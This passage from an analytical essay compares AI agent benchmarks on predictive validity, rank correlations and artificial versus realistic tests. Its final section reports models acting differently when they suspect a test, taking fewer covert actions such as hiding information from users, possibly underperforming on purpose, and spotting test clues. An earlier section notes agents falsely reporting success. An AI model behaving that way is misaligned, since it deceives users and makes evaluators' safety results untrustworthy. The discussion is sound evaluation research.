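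Suppose that 45 of 100 tasks can be completed with scripts and the other 55 require the graphical interface. Agent A completes all 45 scriptable tasks and 25 of the others, while agent B completes 35 of each. Both score 70%, but on the tasks that require the graphical interface, A succeeds 45% of the time and B 64%. The overall score is a fair measure of how many tasks each agent can finish by any means, but it is little help in choosing an agent for a program that has only windows and menus. Separate results for the two groups would be more useful.

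OSWorld also tests how well an agent guesses what an instruction means. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often this seemed to be by far the hardest part of a task. Reviewers who knew more about the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction hopelessly unclear.

People completed 72% of the original tasks, so Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%. But people may have passed some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly, in which case the true share could be higher. An experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gives a better indication of ambiguity's effect. Clearer instructions raised one agent's average by more than ten points and another's by about three.

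Real users make vague requests, and a good assistant should often be able to work out what they want. But in ordinary use an agent can also ask. The original OSWorld has no user to answer, and its scoring programs usually accept only one interpretation, so an agent can pass by a lucky guess but gets no credit for asking a sensible question.

The tasks are also short. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Reyna Abhyankar and colleagues in which the median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. A near-perfect score therefore shows that an agent can do simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs. Epoch AI is less concerned that the tasks run on Linux, because some evidence suggests that training on one operating system helps with another.

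### Whether rankings carry over to other tasks

To measure predictive validity, researchers need a second set of results to compare with the test scores. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, define it as the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on tasks outside it. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If no agents tie, it is

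$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

The paper proposes three checks, each further from the original test:

- Rank the agents on a random part of the test and compare their ranks on the rest.
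- Leave out one kind of work, such as maintaining hydraulic pumps, and see whether the ranking from the other kinds holds there.
- Reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and rank the agents again.

The position paper's team has not yet run these checks, but the paper cites results that show why they matter. In a test of agents that predict equipment failures, the completion rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors. The completion rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests imitated the loose wording of machine operators. The paper also cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

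*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial maintenance competition that provides a direct check of rankings. The competition drew 149 registered teams, but far fewer produced a valid score. Teams could improve either how an agent plans its work or how it carries out a fixed plan. They saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar equipment.

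| Part of the competition | Entries | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

A test can predict the overall level of performance without predicting which entries do best, or the reverse. In planning, public scores were on average 11 points higher than hidden scores, but they predicted the hidden ranking fairly well. In execution, the average hardly changed between the public and hidden tests, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one.

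The execution result is weaker than it looks. With 13 entries, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Every team also had to use the same language model, which probably kept the real differences between entries small. With only 11 scenarios, the score of an entry with a true success rate of 55% would have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. Two scores this noisy could differ even if both sets of scenarios measured the same ability.

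*Beyond Static Leaderboards* counts correlations below 0.85 as support for its claim that rankings don't carry over, but a small test can produce a correlation that low by chance alone. Repeated runs of each agent would help separate noise from real differences between kinds of work.

Even a large, precise test can predict poorly if it is too easy. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, raising Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium reasoning effort made no difference to its OSWorld score but added almost 25 points on OSWorld 2.0.

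### Web agents on more live sites

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which covers 15 websites. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, to test whether web agents were really that good. They ran six agents, and at least two people judged every attempt.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The search-only agent completed 22% of a sample from the new test, compared with 51% of its WebVoyager sample.

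The gap between 90% and 61% has several causes. The new tasks are harder, and WebVoyager's automatic judge often accepted agents' false reports of success. Xue and colleagues also gave each agent the right website to start from and told it not to use Google. This made the test a better measure of how well agents navigate a website, but less like ordinary use, where agents are free to search.

WebVoyager overstated the agents' success rates but may have ranked them reasonably well. In a later comparison in *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents appear on both tests, and only the top two swap ranks.

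The harness affects results on live sites, as it does on OSWorld. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reran Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the tasks with the SeeAct harness and 40.0% with Browser-Use. The Browser-Use run cost about $1,577, compared with $246 for the SeeAct run. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 with SeeAct. A company that uses the same model in a different harness can't assume it will get the published score.

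### What people prefer

Computer Agent Arena, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, compares agents on tasks that users make up. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, prepares the desktop and writes a request. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines, and the user decides which did better and whether each result was correct. After filtering, Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. Three annotators who labelled the same 100 attempts agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for preferences on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

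The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" compared with fixed tests. It gives no correlation, but readers can calculate one from the ranks of the five agents it also compares on OSWorld.

| Agent | Rank by users' votes | Rank on OSWorld | Attempts that users judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 52.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 49.9 |
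| Operator | 4 | 4 | 37.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 35.8 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The paper's chart of the same comparison puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the users' ranking, which would lower the correlation to 0.70. Neither correlation suggests a reversal, but five agents are too few to rule out chance. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time, and at least 0.70 about 12% of the time.

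The clearest exception is CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. It had a leading reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, but users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct, and it came fifth overall. Adding it to the table as OSWorld's top agent would reduce the correlation from 0.90 to 0.37. The evidence for a mismatch between OSWorld and users' preferences therefore depends heavily on one agent with only 110 votes.

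Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often used code where clicking would have worked better. This supports the concern that OSWorld rewards scripting too much. However, users watched a recording of the screen, which didn't show what the code was doing or why it failed. They judged CoAct-1 to be correct more often than Operator but still ranked it lower, perhaps partly because they couldn't follow its work.

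Correctness was the strongest predictor of which agent users voted for. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, though the questions may not have caused the wins.

These votes are closer to real use than a fixed set of tasks, but most of the users were paid participants who invented a request for the study and had nothing to lose if the agent got it wrong. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, describe a similar commercial service that would collect new tasks continuously. They argue that any fixed set drifts away from what people currently ask of agents, though they accept that fixed sets are better for repeating a particular test. Their figures are illustrations and simulations, so they don't show that the service predicts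 real use better than a fixed set does.

### Evidence from working practice

The closest check of a benchmark against professional standards comes from programming. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI model tries to fix a reported bug in open-source software, and the fix counts as successful if it passes automated tests. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes such projects accept, to review 296 AI-written fixes. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

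METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' inconsistency. It also showed them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote them, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores.

Some of the rejected repairs only had poor style, but others failed to fix the fault or broke something else. SWE-bench Verified uses real faults in real software, but the gap still appeared because the automated tests check less than a maintainer does. Similarly, OSWorld's scoring programs can confirm that a document contains the right text but not that a manager would accept it. The 24-point figure doesn't apply to desktop work, though. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to the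 maintainers' comments as a human programmer would.

*AlphaEval* (2026) takes its 94 tasks from organisations that use agents in their main business. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100, and the same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex software. Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, which is good evidence that one overall score hides large differences between kinds of work. But taking tasks from companies doesn't by itself show that the scores predict how agents perform there.

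Most tests also differ from the way companies use agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a survey of 306 practitioners by Melissa Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. An agent in OSWorld 2.0 can take 500 steps without anyone checking its work. The survey also found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, so many companies must already have judgements that researchers could compare with test scores.

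None of these studies makes that comparison for OSWorld or ToolSandbox. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges the same gap in its own field, as it has no data linking agents' rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override them. To fill the gap, researchers would have to give several agents the same job in a workplace and check whether the test's ranking matched the results. Until someone does this, the claim that a more realistic desktop test better predicts workplace performance is plausible but unproven.

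### The case for artificial tests

Not every test has to predict performance in the world, as the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). One of his examples was Harry Harlow's experiment with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth figure even when a wire figure supplied the milk. Monkeys in the wild meet neither figure, but the experiment still counted against a theory of the time that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, because the theory made a clear prediction about that artificial situation.

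The clinic experiment by Kadu and colleagues works the same way. Only the information on the confirmation page differed between conditions, so the results are strong evidence that Claude Opus 5 could use the new location but usually didn't look for it.

A realistic office task would have made those explanations harder to separate, because an agent might also have misread an email, clicked the wrong date or run out of steps. ToolSandbox found that some models switched on a connection and tried to use it at the same moment. That finding also came from a small artificial phone environment, where the designers controlled which tool depended on which setting.

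An experiment like Kadu and colleagues' can't measure how common a problem is, such as how often clinics move appointments without notice or what share of agents' mistakes in real offices comes from outdated information.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite dataset can represent general ability, because someone always has to choose its contents. They preferred tests with a specific, stated purpose. OSWorld's 369 tasks are also a selection, which a realistic desktop can make harder to notice because the whole computer is present even though the tasks use only a small part of it.

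### The reply from those who favour realism

D'Oro and colleagues write that toy interfaces lack the ecological validity to predict how agents will perform in deployment. They offer no measurements to support this claim, and it is hard to confirm or refute because workplace data is scarce.

A better argument for realism is that researchers can only isolate a cause they have already thought of. When Wang and colleagues asked people to bring their own tasks, the agents' failures included losing track of a repetitive job halfway through, guessing at missing file names, and adding text instead of replacing it. OSWorld's real interface had exposed inaccurate clicks in the same way. Also, an agent that handles a long task, a vague request and a changing fact separately may still fail when all three occur together.

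Researchers can use a realistic test to find a failure, then a controlled experiment to find its cause. They can also vary one feature of a realistic environment at a time, as D'Oro and colleagues do with the contents and appearance of their phone apps. This takes more resources than a toy experiment, but the result applies to software that looks like what people use.

### Models that recognise a test

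Realism also matters when researchers test how an agent behaves and not only what it can do, because an agent that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from those of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research published the same year, models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

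An agent's ability can often be measured even if it recognizes that it is being tested. An agent that knows a spreadsheet is part of a benchmark still has to fill it in correctly, though it could deliberately do badly or look up the answer. Recognition can undermine a safety test, however. OSWorld 2.0, for example, checks whether an agent publishes a secret access key. If the agent left the key out because the situation looked like a trap, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in a real project.

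Artificial experiments are especially vulnerable to this problem. Mook's defence of artificial experiments assumes that the subject responds to the situation, not to being in an experiment. Harlow's monkeys did not know they were in an experiment, but a language model may have read about tests much like the one it is taking.

Some of the measures that make tests repeatable also help an agent detect that it is being tested. Imitation websites have unfamiliar names, and a prompt may tell the agent to accept that the date is years in the past. Removing such clues can make detection less likely, but researchers can't be sure that they have found them all. They can instead run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the agent behaves differently, its safety score depends partly on whether it detects the test. If it behaves the same, the result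 is more reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may have detected the test both times.
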